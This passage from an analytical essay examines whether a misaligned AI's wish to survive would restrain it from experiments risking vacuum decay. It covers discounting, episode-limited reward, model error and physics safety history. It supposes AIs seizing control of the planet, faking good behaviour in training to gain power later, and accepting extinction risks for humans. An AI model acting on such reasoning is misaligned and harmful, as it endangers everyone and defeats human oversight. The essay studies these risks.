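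Even an AI that stops expanding while it waits loses little by waiting. Ord puts the cosmic event horizon 16.5 billion light-years away. It moves closer by about one light-year a year, measured in today's distances, so the volume of space that the AI could still reach shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. An AI that valued only the number of galaxies it could settle would accept a pause of about 55 million years to avoid a 1% risk of decay.

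The tiny black hole with a 14% risk shows how waiting can change the decision. If making it would raise the AI's resources by 20%, the limit is 16.7%. An AI with proportional utility that had to choose at once would go ahead, with an expected value of 1.03 times its present resources. If it could first measure whether the Higgs vacuum is metastable, its expected value would rise to 1.06. The post's guesses make a stable vacuum 30% likely, and in that case the AI could make the black hole safely. If the vacuum proved metastable, the risk would be 20%, which is over the limit, and the AI would refrain. It would therefore never risk destroying itself, provided the measurement and the physics behind it were correct.

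Bostrom's work on singletons gives another reason to think that such an AI would lose little by waiting. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion-forum summary of a chapter of his book, describes a "wise singleton" as one that is patient and savvy about existential risks. Bostrom asks how capable such a singleton would need to be to take over much of the accessible universe, and human intelligence appears to be enough. If so, the AI could get most of what it wants with safe methods and would gain only a little more from dangerous experiments.

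But "wise" here includes patience and an understanding of the danger, and a misaligned AI might lack one or both. An AI would see a greater loss in waiting if it discounted the future heavily or expected a rival to run the experiment first.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting can also be deadly. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because people alive today will die if nothing changes. His models suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for these people. A secure AI that can repair itself is in the opposite position, because waiting does not kill it. But an AI that expects humans to replace it next year is in a similar position to the patient, and could decide to take the same gamble.

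### The AI's limit and ours

A misaligned AI keeps the new energy or knowledge from a successful experiment, while a failed one kills everyone. Humans who have survived alongside such an AI gain nothing from a success, so the top of the fraction is zero and so is their acceptable risk. An AI with proportional utility would accept a risk of almost 1% for a gain of 1%. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.5% risk means 40 million expected deaths, which the AI's calculation leaves out.

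Sharing the gain would narrow the gap only a little. If humans received a tenth of the benefit of an experiment that raised the AI's resources by 1%, and their lives improved in proportion, they would gain 0.1% and should accept a risk of about 0.1%. Humans might sometimes accept more risk than the AI, provided it shared benefits such as cures. A dying person has more use for a cure than a nearly satisfied AI has for more energy, and Jones's figures for longer life show how large a risk such a gain can justify.

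The forum questioner worried that an AI that fears decay would act to stop humans from causing it, and the formula also shows when it would. Suppose an AI at R = 10 sees a one-in-1,000 chance that humans will cause decay. Taking control of the planet would remove that danger, but a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing. It gains from trying only if its chance of failure is below about one in 1,000. A weak AI would therefore leave humans alone, while one powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning would try to take control.

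*Risk-Averse AIs* discusses a similar worry, that risk-averse AIs might seize power to prevent catastrophes, and argues that payment would usually dissuade them. An AI that can spend its pay on softening a disaster will often prefer that to a less certain chance of preventing the disaster. This argument assumes the AI could still spend money after the disaster. Vacuum decay would make that impossible, so payment would dissuade the AI only if what it bought beforehand still counted towards its goal.

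Making the experiments safer can leave humans worse off. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent from deploying advanced AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. The same can happen with vacuum decay. If an experiment offers a 1% gain and carries a 5% risk, an AI with proportional utility refuses it, so humans face no danger from it. If better equipment cuts the risk to 0.9%, the AI runs the experiment, and humans face a 0.9% chance of extinction for no benefit.

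## Short planning horizons

The limits in the previous section assume a patient AI, which values a benefit in a thousand years as much as the same benefit today. An AI that gives little weight to the distant future has less to lose from vacuum decay, so it will accept a higher risk of decay for a quick gain.

### Discounting

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent gives less weight to later outcomes. At 1% a year, a benefit one year away counts for about 99% as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit a century away counts for 37%. Over longer periods, even a low rate reduces the weight to almost nothing. *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post on the ethics of helping future people, calculates that at 1% a year the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third as much as one person's welfare today.

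Suppose an AI expects the same benefit every year forever. Adding up the discounted years gives a total of 1/d years of present benefit, where d is the discount rate. The whole future is therefore worth 100 years of present benefit at 1% a year, and only ten years at 10%. Decay would cost the AI this total. If a successful experiment brings an immediate gain worth k years of present benefit, the formula for acceptable risk becomes

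p < k/(k + 1/d)

| Discount rate | Value of a steady future, in years of present benefit | Limit for a gain worth one year | Limit for a gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth a year | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 1% a year | 100 | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 10% a year | 10 | 9.1% | 50% |

The limit rises with the discount rate because the gain comes immediately, while most of the loss lies in the future. If the experiment instead raised the AI's output by 1% forever, discounting would shrink the gain and the loss by the same proportion, and the limit would be 0.99% at every discount rate.

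Even then, an impatient AI has less reason to wait until an experiment is safe. Suppose a century of research would remove the risk from the experiment that raises output by 1%. An AI that discounts the future by a millionth a year loses about 0.01% of the gain by waiting, so it waits if the present risk is above about one in a million. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year loses 63% of the gain, so it waits only if the risk is above about 0.6%. It would run an experiment with a 0.5% risk today even if it knew that a century of research would make the experiment safe.

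An AI can also act impatiently even if impatience isn't built into its goals. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, next year's benefits are 10% less likely, and it will act much as if it discounted the future by 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find the same effect for people: the risk of human extinction makes them more impatient, so the greater the risk, the less incentive they have to invest in avoiding it. The risk of an individual's death matters less in their model because people can partly or fully offset it by having children. An AI could similarly offset the loss of one copy by making others, but vacuum decay would destroy those too. An AI that expected someone else to trigger decay soon would therefore have less reason to refrain from risking it.

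### Deadlines and single tasks

An AI with a deadline gives full weight to everything before it and none to anything after. If the AI has T years left, each as good as the present one, it loses T years if decay occurs. The highest risk it accepts for a gain worth k years of present benefit is therefore k/(k + T). For a gain worth one year, that limit is 1% with 99 years left, 10% with nine years left, 50% with one year left and 99.7% on the last day. An AI that had been careful with a dangerous machine for a century could therefore become reckless in its final week.

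Reinforcement learning could produce an AI with a very short planning horizon. In this training, a model makes many separate attempts at tasks, called episodes, and the developers reinforce whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Two concepts of an episode*, part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, defines an episode as the stretch of time whose outcomes directly affect the updates to the model. A model might learn to care only about its score in the current episode, and not about anything that happens afterwards.

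Suppose such an AI is running a physics experiment and will receive a score out of 100 at the end of the day. It expects 60 if it stays within safe settings, and 90 if it exceeds them without causing decay. Decay would prevent the scoring, which is equivalent to a score of 0, so the AI accepts a risk of decay of up to (90 − 60)/90, or 33%. It gives no weight to the risk that equipment left running overnight will cause decay after the scoring.

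*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a LessWrong post, considers whether AIs whose final goal is reward would want it only in the current episode or also in other episodes, such as those of every copy of the same model. For models in the near future, it gives 55% to the first possibility and 45% to the second. One argument for the narrower goal is that episodes may come to interact. If several copies work on one program and developers score each copy's part separately, a copy that stops to help another loses points, so training discourages helping. An argument for the broader goal is that models learn from text that refers to an AI by a single name, which may lead a model to identify with all its copies.

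The post considers the narrower type easier to control, because an AI that wants nothing after the current episode has no long-term ambitions and does not mind if its developers stop using it. Such an AI would also have no reason to spend decades building machines that could trigger decay. But if somebody else built such a machine and put this AI in charge of it, the AI's short horizon would make it a dangerous operator.

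Caring about other copies does not solve this problem by itself. The post mentions models that might value reward beyond the current episode but only in the near term. If such a model cared about all its copies but looked only a week ahead, it would count just one week of the reward they would lose to vacuum decay.

Training on long-term goals might lengthen an AI's planning horizon. Carlsmith argues that it makes goals that extend beyond the training episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or developers use short ones that reward progress towards a distant result. For example, a company might reward a model each day for decisions that look likely to raise the company's profits over many years. If the company judges those decisions well enough, the model may score highest by pursuing long-term profit in earnest. A model with that goal would lose much more from vacuum decay than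 one that wanted only today's score. But Carlsmith's main concern is that long-term goals give an AI a motive to fake good behaviour during training so it can gain power later. Training that made an AI more careful about vacuum decay could therefore make it more dangerous to humans in other ways.

### Whether distance removes the restraint

Running the experiment far away would not change the highest risk an impatient AI would accept. If decay started 1,000 light-years from home, the bubble would take about 1,000 years to arrive, and an AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would divide that loss by about 21,000. Any news or energy from a success would take just as long to arrive, so the AI would divide the gain by the same number. The limit would remain k/(k + 1/d), though the AI would care much less whether the experiment took place.

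Running a risky experiment far away helps the AI only if the gain arrives before the bubble. If the AI discounts future benefits at 1% a year, certain destruction in 1,000 years is equivalent to losing less than two days of present benefit. Suppose it is sending out a probe to run such an experiment, and one safety check would mean giving up two days of benefit now. The AI would skip the check even if it knew that decay would follow and destroy it in 1,000 years. An AI that discounted at 0.0001% a year would value the same loss at about 999,000 years of present benefit and would do the check.

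The decision also has to be hard to reverse. Suppose an AI keeps a small black hole as a source of power, and the hole could trigger decay once it had almost evaporated. The AI would get the energy first and face the danger later, but it could prevent the danger by feeding the hole matter. Even an impatient AI would want to do so once the last stage of evaporation was a few years away. But with the probe, the AI might have no later chance to add the missing check.

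An agent that wants to use resources quickly could even gain from vacuum decay. One commenter on a discussion forum imagined such an agent starting a bubble of decay inside its own territory. The territory's outer shell would then last only until the bubble reached it, so rivals who wanted to use the resources slowly might fight over it less. If the shell has 1,000 years left, an agent that discounts the future at 1% a year still values it at more than 99.99% of its earlier value, while a rival that discounts at a millionth a year values it at only 0.1%.

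The commenter offered this only as a possibility. An obvious weakness is that the bubble would spread beyond the territory, so patient neighbours would have a very strong reason to attack before the agent could start it.

### Time preferences measured in AI models

Researchers have measured AI models' time preferences mostly by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and the results conflict. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every language model tested discounted the future more steeply than humans do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reported discount rates three to eight times lower than those of humans.

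Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they used the answers to work out the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which gives a benefit after t years a weight of 1/(1 + rt), where r sets its steepness. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The main analysis excluded any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

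A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than a curve with the constant yearly rate used so far. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbolic discounter can reverse its decision as a choice comes closer. Suppose r is 1, and an experiment brings an immediate gain of 1 but certainly causes a loss of 5 ten years later. A century beforehand, the AI gives the gain a weight of 1/101 and the loss a weight of 1/111, so it plans to refuse. On the day, the weights are 1 and 1/11, so the loss counts for only 0.45 and the AI goes ahead. It could prevent this by dismantling the equipment while it still preferred to refuse.

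Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire measures discount rates per day, and even the low rates they found are high for decisions about vacuum decay. At an eighth of the human rate, a model would value a reward one year away at about 63% of the same reward today, compared with 17% for humans. With hyperbolic discounting at that rate, a steady future lasting a billion years is worth only about 34 years of present benefit, so the AI would accept an almost 3% risk of losing that future for a gain worth one year.

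Answers about money probably don't reveal how an AI would treat its own future. The models never receive the money, and they may be repeating what they have learned about interest rates or how people answer such questions. Their preferences are also often inconsistent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the researchers expected models to become more willing to wait as the later reward grew and less willing as the delay lengthened. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

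Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and asked which was better given a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, depending largely on which option appeared first. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed over longer periods.

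A capable model may therefore take its horizon from its instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to focus on the future. Developers may also be able to change a model's horizon by adjusting its internal signals as it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and raised the odds that it favoured the long-term option by a factor of about 3.4, although stronger adjustments made its writing worse. Both results concern small, reversible choices, and neither shows that a model would keep a long horizon when it had a strong reason to hurry.

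### Whether a powerful AI would plan far ahead

One reply is that an AI able to take and keep control of the world would probably be patient. Taking control means giving up benefits now for larger ones later, which an AI that wanted only today's reward would have no reason to do. Some impatience comes from poor forecasting, because an agent that cannot predict what its actions will do in a century has little reason to plan that far ahead. That kind of impatience should fade as an AI becomes more capable, and it matters little for vacuum decay because the bubble's effects are easy to predict.

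The reply rules out very impatient AIs better than moderately impatient ones. Suppose the accelerators that could trigger decay take 50 years to build and bring no benefit until then. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would build them only if the eventual benefit were at least 117 times the initial cost. At 1% a year, the benefit would have to be only 1.6 times the cost, so the AI might well build them. It would then accept a decay risk of almost 1% for a gain worth one year, so even though it plans over decades, it would not refuse a one-in-1,000 risk for the same gain.

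*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a forum post, argues that constant discounting outweighs any gain from expanding into space. In a simple version of the argument, an AI spreads in every direction at the speed of light, so the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the present value of each year's resources peaks after 300 years, and by year 1,000 it has fallen to about 3% of that peak. A billion further years of expansion would add almost nothing to what the AI stands to lose from vacuum decay.

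An AI can also plan well without caring about the distant future. It might spend two centuries preparing to finish a project by a fixed date, and have nothing left to protect once the date was near.

An impatient AI could also be given control by others. A commenter on *Against Discount Rates*, a LessWrong post, agreed that agents who care little about the future can do it great damage if somebody gives them the power. Humans or a more patient AI might spend centuries building a dangerous machine, for good reasons and with great care, and then hand its operation to a system trained to finish each day's work by evening.

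## Mistaken estimates of the risk

The AIs in the last two sections knew the true probability of decay and only had to decide whether to accept it. A real AI would have to rely on its own estimate, which could be wrong. Wanting to survive would give it a reason to be careful, but not the knowledge of what is dangerous. Even an AI that feared vacuum decay more than anything else could cause it by running an experiment it had calculated to be safe.

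The wish to survive helps indirectly, since an AI with more to lose has more reason to check its calculations. But its estimate of the risk also determines how much checking seems worthwhile. Suppose an AI expects a billion years of steady output and puts the risk of an experiment at one in a trillion. Removing that risk would be worth a trillionth of its future, or about nine hours of output. If the true risk is one in a billion, removing it would be worth a year of output, so the AI would stop checking much too early.

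### Overlooking the danger and underrating it

The reply to the forum questioner was that an AI able to run a fatal experiment would know of the danger. This is convincing for vacuum decay in general, since an AI that learned from human writing would have read about it. It is less convincing for particular experiments, because the experts who disagree about whether tiny black holes could trigger decay all know that decay is possible, and one side must still be wrong.

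The questioner's worry about a preference for simple theories applies mainly to an AI that discards every theory except the simplest. Suppose two theories fit all the observations, and the one that allows vacuum decay takes ten more bits to write down. An AI that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit would give the longer theory a weight of about one in 1,000. If the longer theory implies that an experiment would certainly cause decay, the AI should put the risk at about 0.1%, which is enough to rule out an experiment with a small gain. An AI that kept only the shorter theory would put the risk at zero.

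An AI that favored simple theories would still accept that the vacuum is metastable, since the Standard Model implies this at today's measured values. But if it trusted the model with nothing added, it would also think that only something like Strumia's thousand converging Higgs bosons could trigger decay, and it would overlook any kind of decay that depends on quantum gravity.

Some errors come from facts that nobody has discovered yet. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's temperature and heat conduction to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin did not allow for the heat from radioactive decay because nobody knew that radioactivity existed, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

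### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the stated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is right. The second is the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the risk in that case.

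Suppose an AI's argument puts the risk of an experiment at one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). There is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion, to the risk. That is a thousand times the AI's estimate, so almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
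|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10.01% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The second row is Ord and colleagues' example. The last two rows have the same total because lowering a stated risk that is already far below the second term barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. Randall's point also applies to the estimated one-in-10⁸⁶⁸ chance that a natural bubble has reached Earth, which assumes that the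 Standard Model holds at very high energies.

The importance of this correction depends on how much risk the AI would accept. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would take a risk of almost 1% for a 1% gain, so it would go ahead at any of the three lower totals. The nearly satisfied AI described earlier, with R = 10, would accept a risk of only about one in 230,000 for the same gain. If it calculated a risk of 10⁻¹², but the calculation had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the risk in that case were 1%, the total risk would be about one in 100,000. The AI should then refuse, but it would proceed if it ignored the chance of error. Model error therefore matters most for AIs that accept only tiny risks, which are the ones the restraint argument relies on most.

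For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it. But when an argument puts the risk at one in a trillion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so correcting nearly any mistake that matters would raise the estimate.

A second objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel. An experiment that creates conditions found nowhere in nature is different, because there is a known way it could cause vacuum decay and no known way that not running it could.

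They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and people should take stated risks at face value, a stated risk of 10⁻⁹ would still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

### Errors in theories, models and calculations

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues write the chance that all three are good enough as P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), for theory T, model M and calculation C. Separating the three makes it easier to see which errors a more capable reasoner could remove.

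People often make calculation errors. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues therefore think that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. As a rough guide to whole papers, they cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The estimate comes from medicine, where most retractions followed unintentional errors, and the rate may be lower in physics.

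The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. One safety argument for a collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of producing dangerous strange matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion bound.

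The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took this approach in 2008 for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

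### Choosing the experiment that looks safest

An AI that wants to survive would probably compare many designs for an experiment and pick the one with the lowest estimated risk. This makes a hidden mistake more likely, because an error in the safety analysis can make a design look safest.

For example, suppose the AI considers 1,000 designs, each with a true risk of one in 1,000. Its analysis is right 99% of the time, but 1% of the time an error makes the design look perfectly safe. About ten designs will look perfectly safe, and the AI will choose one of them. Any one analysis had only a 1% chance of being flawed, but the analysis of the chosen design is certain to be, because only an error can make a design look perfectly safe.

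Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it also arises when errors are small and equally likely in either direction. Suppose every design has a true risk of one in 10,000 and the AI's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten either way. The lowest of 100 estimates will usually be about 300 times too low, and the lowest of 10,000 about 7,000 times too low. A more capable AI that searched more designs would therefore underestimate the risk of its chosen design by more, unless its estimates also became more accurate.

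The AI can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar designs, and moving it further when its estimates are less reliable. To do that properly, it needs to know how unreliable they are. In most fields, it could find out by comparing past estimates with what happened.

### Why experience cannot correct the estimate

People learn how dangerous most things are from accidents, including small ones. An airline can study minor failures, and astronomers can use the many small craters on the Earth to estimate how often large asteroids hit it. Ord and colleagues recommend testing risk estimates by asking what they imply about smaller, more common disasters.

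An AI couldn't learn about vacuum decay from a smaller accident, because a bubble either disappears or destroys everyone who could have learned from it. It also couldn't learn from another civilisation's mistake, since the bubble would arrive almost together with the news. A laboratory might produce something like a near miss. In Strumia's simulation, for example, a wave slightly too weak to cause decay formed a ball of strong Higgs field that then dissolved. But only an AI that already suspected the danger would recognise such a ball as a near miss.

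An AI's record of past experiments will therefore always show zero disasters. This is still evidence of safety, though weaker than it looks. Suppose each experiment has a 1% risk. After 100 experiments, about 37% of AIs would still exist, all with perfect records. If such an AI began by treating all levels of risk as equally likely, it would now estimate the next risk at one in 102, close to the true 1%. If it divided the number of disasters by the number of experiments, it would get zero. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was below one in a million, it would need about three million safe experiments of the same kind.

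Experience helps even less if all the experiments rely on the same theory. For the argument with a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a risk of one in 1,000 per experiment if it is, 1,000 safe experiments would lower the chance of a flaw only to about one in 2.7 million. By then, the AI would have run a total risk of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, instead of the 10⁻⁹ that its calculations implied.

### Cosmic rays as natural experiments

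Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Moon, the Earth's atmosphere and each other at energies far above those of human colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued from this in 1983 that no foreseeable collider was likely to trigger vacuum decay, because if such collisions could cause it, cosmic rays should have done so long ago.

This argument avoids many theoretical assumptions, but Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, explains why it can't avoid all of them. He was examining a different danger, that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a lump of strange matter that would consume the Earth. The collider smashed gold nuclei together, while the best evidence from the Moon came from cosmic-ray iron hitting iron. The Moon's survival gives a strong limit on the risk if iron behaves like gold in these collisions,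 but no useful limit if only nuclei as heavy as gold count. The limit therefore depends on a judgement about which natural collisions are similar enough, and Kent argues that a very small bound on the risk requires equally great confidence in that judgement.

Some of his other doubts don't apply to vacuum decay. A lump of strange matter made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up inside the Moon, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to survive. A bubble above the critical size would grow whatever its initial speed. But the question of similarity still applies. The dense states that Strumia describes have not occurred in nature, so an AI could treat cosmic rays as evidence that collisions between two particles are safe, but they provide no evidence about the experiments most likely to trigger decay.

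*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. That survival alone would be consistent with bubbles sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Astronomers can see that other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, which limits how common those disasters are. They can't limit the rate of vacuum decay this way, because nobody can see that a bubble has destroyed a distant region until the bubble arrives.

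Tegmark and Bostrom based their estimate on when the Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. It formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with many other planets. If decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets with observers on them, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence.

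They then estimated the risk from accelerators. A safety report had suggested that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, so a natural rate of at most one in a billion years meant an accelerator risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year. They stated explicitly that this limit holds only if nature produces equivalent events more often than the experiment does.

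In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that a planet's formation date usually gives no information about the rate of disasters. A passing black hole could destroy a planet but could not stop one from forming there a billion years later, so late planets would be no rarer. This objection does not apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble would also prevent later planets from forming. His second objection, which does apply, was that under the most cautious assumptions the safety report had shown only that accelerator disasters were at least ten times rarer than natural ones. That would raise the upper limit on the rate of accelerator disasters from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

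### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. This bias became known as the anthropic shadow. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humans survive it. The paper uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

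For example, if P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors will find a catastrophe only one time in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate they observe. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. On this view, an AI could learn nothing from the fact that vacuum decay has never happened.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic for how often survivors should expect to see catastrophes if they already know the true chance. But Thomas argues that people estimating the risk must work the other way, inferring the chance from what they have seen. For them, long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and Thomas shows that this exactly offsets the shadow.

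Thomas illustrates this with two observers. Jack lives on the Earth, where a supervolcano could have ended life in any past generation. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's history. She would have existed even if life on the Earth had ended, so she can treat its record like a series of coin tosses, and a long run without disasters makes her confident that disasters are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth, and Thomas argues that he should draw the same conclusion, because it makes no difference that he could not have seen a fatal eruption.

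A discussion of Thomas's paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), includes a small example of this. The yearly risk of extinction is assumed equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one safe year, the chance that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to about 36%. A commenter got the same answer under two rival theories of how to reason about one's own existence.

Another commenter replied that a second planet brings back a small shadow under one of the two theories, on which a person should reason as if picked at random from everyone who ever exists. This raises the figure from 36% to 38.5%. He thought any such shadow would be small in practice, and that the theory producing it was unreasonable anyway. Toby Crisford had already questioned the idea in an earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, where he called his conclusion extremely uncertain.

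Thomas also reworked the limit on vacuum decay. He based it on the fact that no bubble has destroyed this region in 13.7 billion years, rather than on when planets form. On the 95% standard, that rules out an average time to decay of less than about 4.5 billion years, a stronger limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

If Thomas is right that there is no anthropic shadow, an AI can take the age of the universe as ordinary evidence that natural decay is rare. It would still have no evidence about new experiments that create conditions that have never occurred naturally.

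### Physicists who shared the fate of their experiments

People have run experiments that some feared would kill everyone, including those in charge. These cases are evidence about how well a shared risk of death works as a safeguard.

Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, held in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found it unreasonable to expect nitrogen nuclei to spread the reaction, and thought an unlimited chain reaction even less likely. But they noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory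 experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable.

Their analysis did not estimate the probability. Years later, the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He had apparently decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly below that. When Kent asked about this in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe, a senior member of the project, replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

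The physicists took the danger seriously, and their physics was right. But people close to the project disagreed about whether there was a probability estimate to compare with a limit. If Compton meant three in a million as a real risk, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, even though he shared the risk himself.

In 1999, public worry about the RHIC collider led Brookhaven to commission a review, and a second group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote its own. Both groups concentrated on strange matter and found strong theoretical reasons to think that a disaster was impossible. They also used cosmic rays to calculate upper limits on the risk, and Kent found serious mistakes in how they described those limits.

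The CERN group's main limit on the risk was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and the group claimed that running the machine for 500 million years would therefore be safe. But with a risk that high in each decade, running it for 500 million years would more likely than not destroy the Earth. The Brookhaven reviewers said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed the reassurances and said that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent notes that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version in April 2003.

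With six billion people alive, the CERN group's limit was consistent with up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By comparison with British rules on nuclear waste, he concluded that a consistent limit for the risk of killing everyone would be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He stressed that the collider figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

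These physicists misdescribed the risk even though a disaster would have killed them too. They seem to have been so sure of the theory that they took little care over the numbers. Their confidence was probably justified, but an AI would feel the same confidence in a theory that was wrong.

Ord and colleagues count Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survival as another flaw in the RHIC review, one that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right, it was not a flaw. Experts can disagree for two decades about whether a safety argument contains a mistake, so an AI might struggle to estimate the chance that its own argument contains one.

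On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which greatly increased the yield. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

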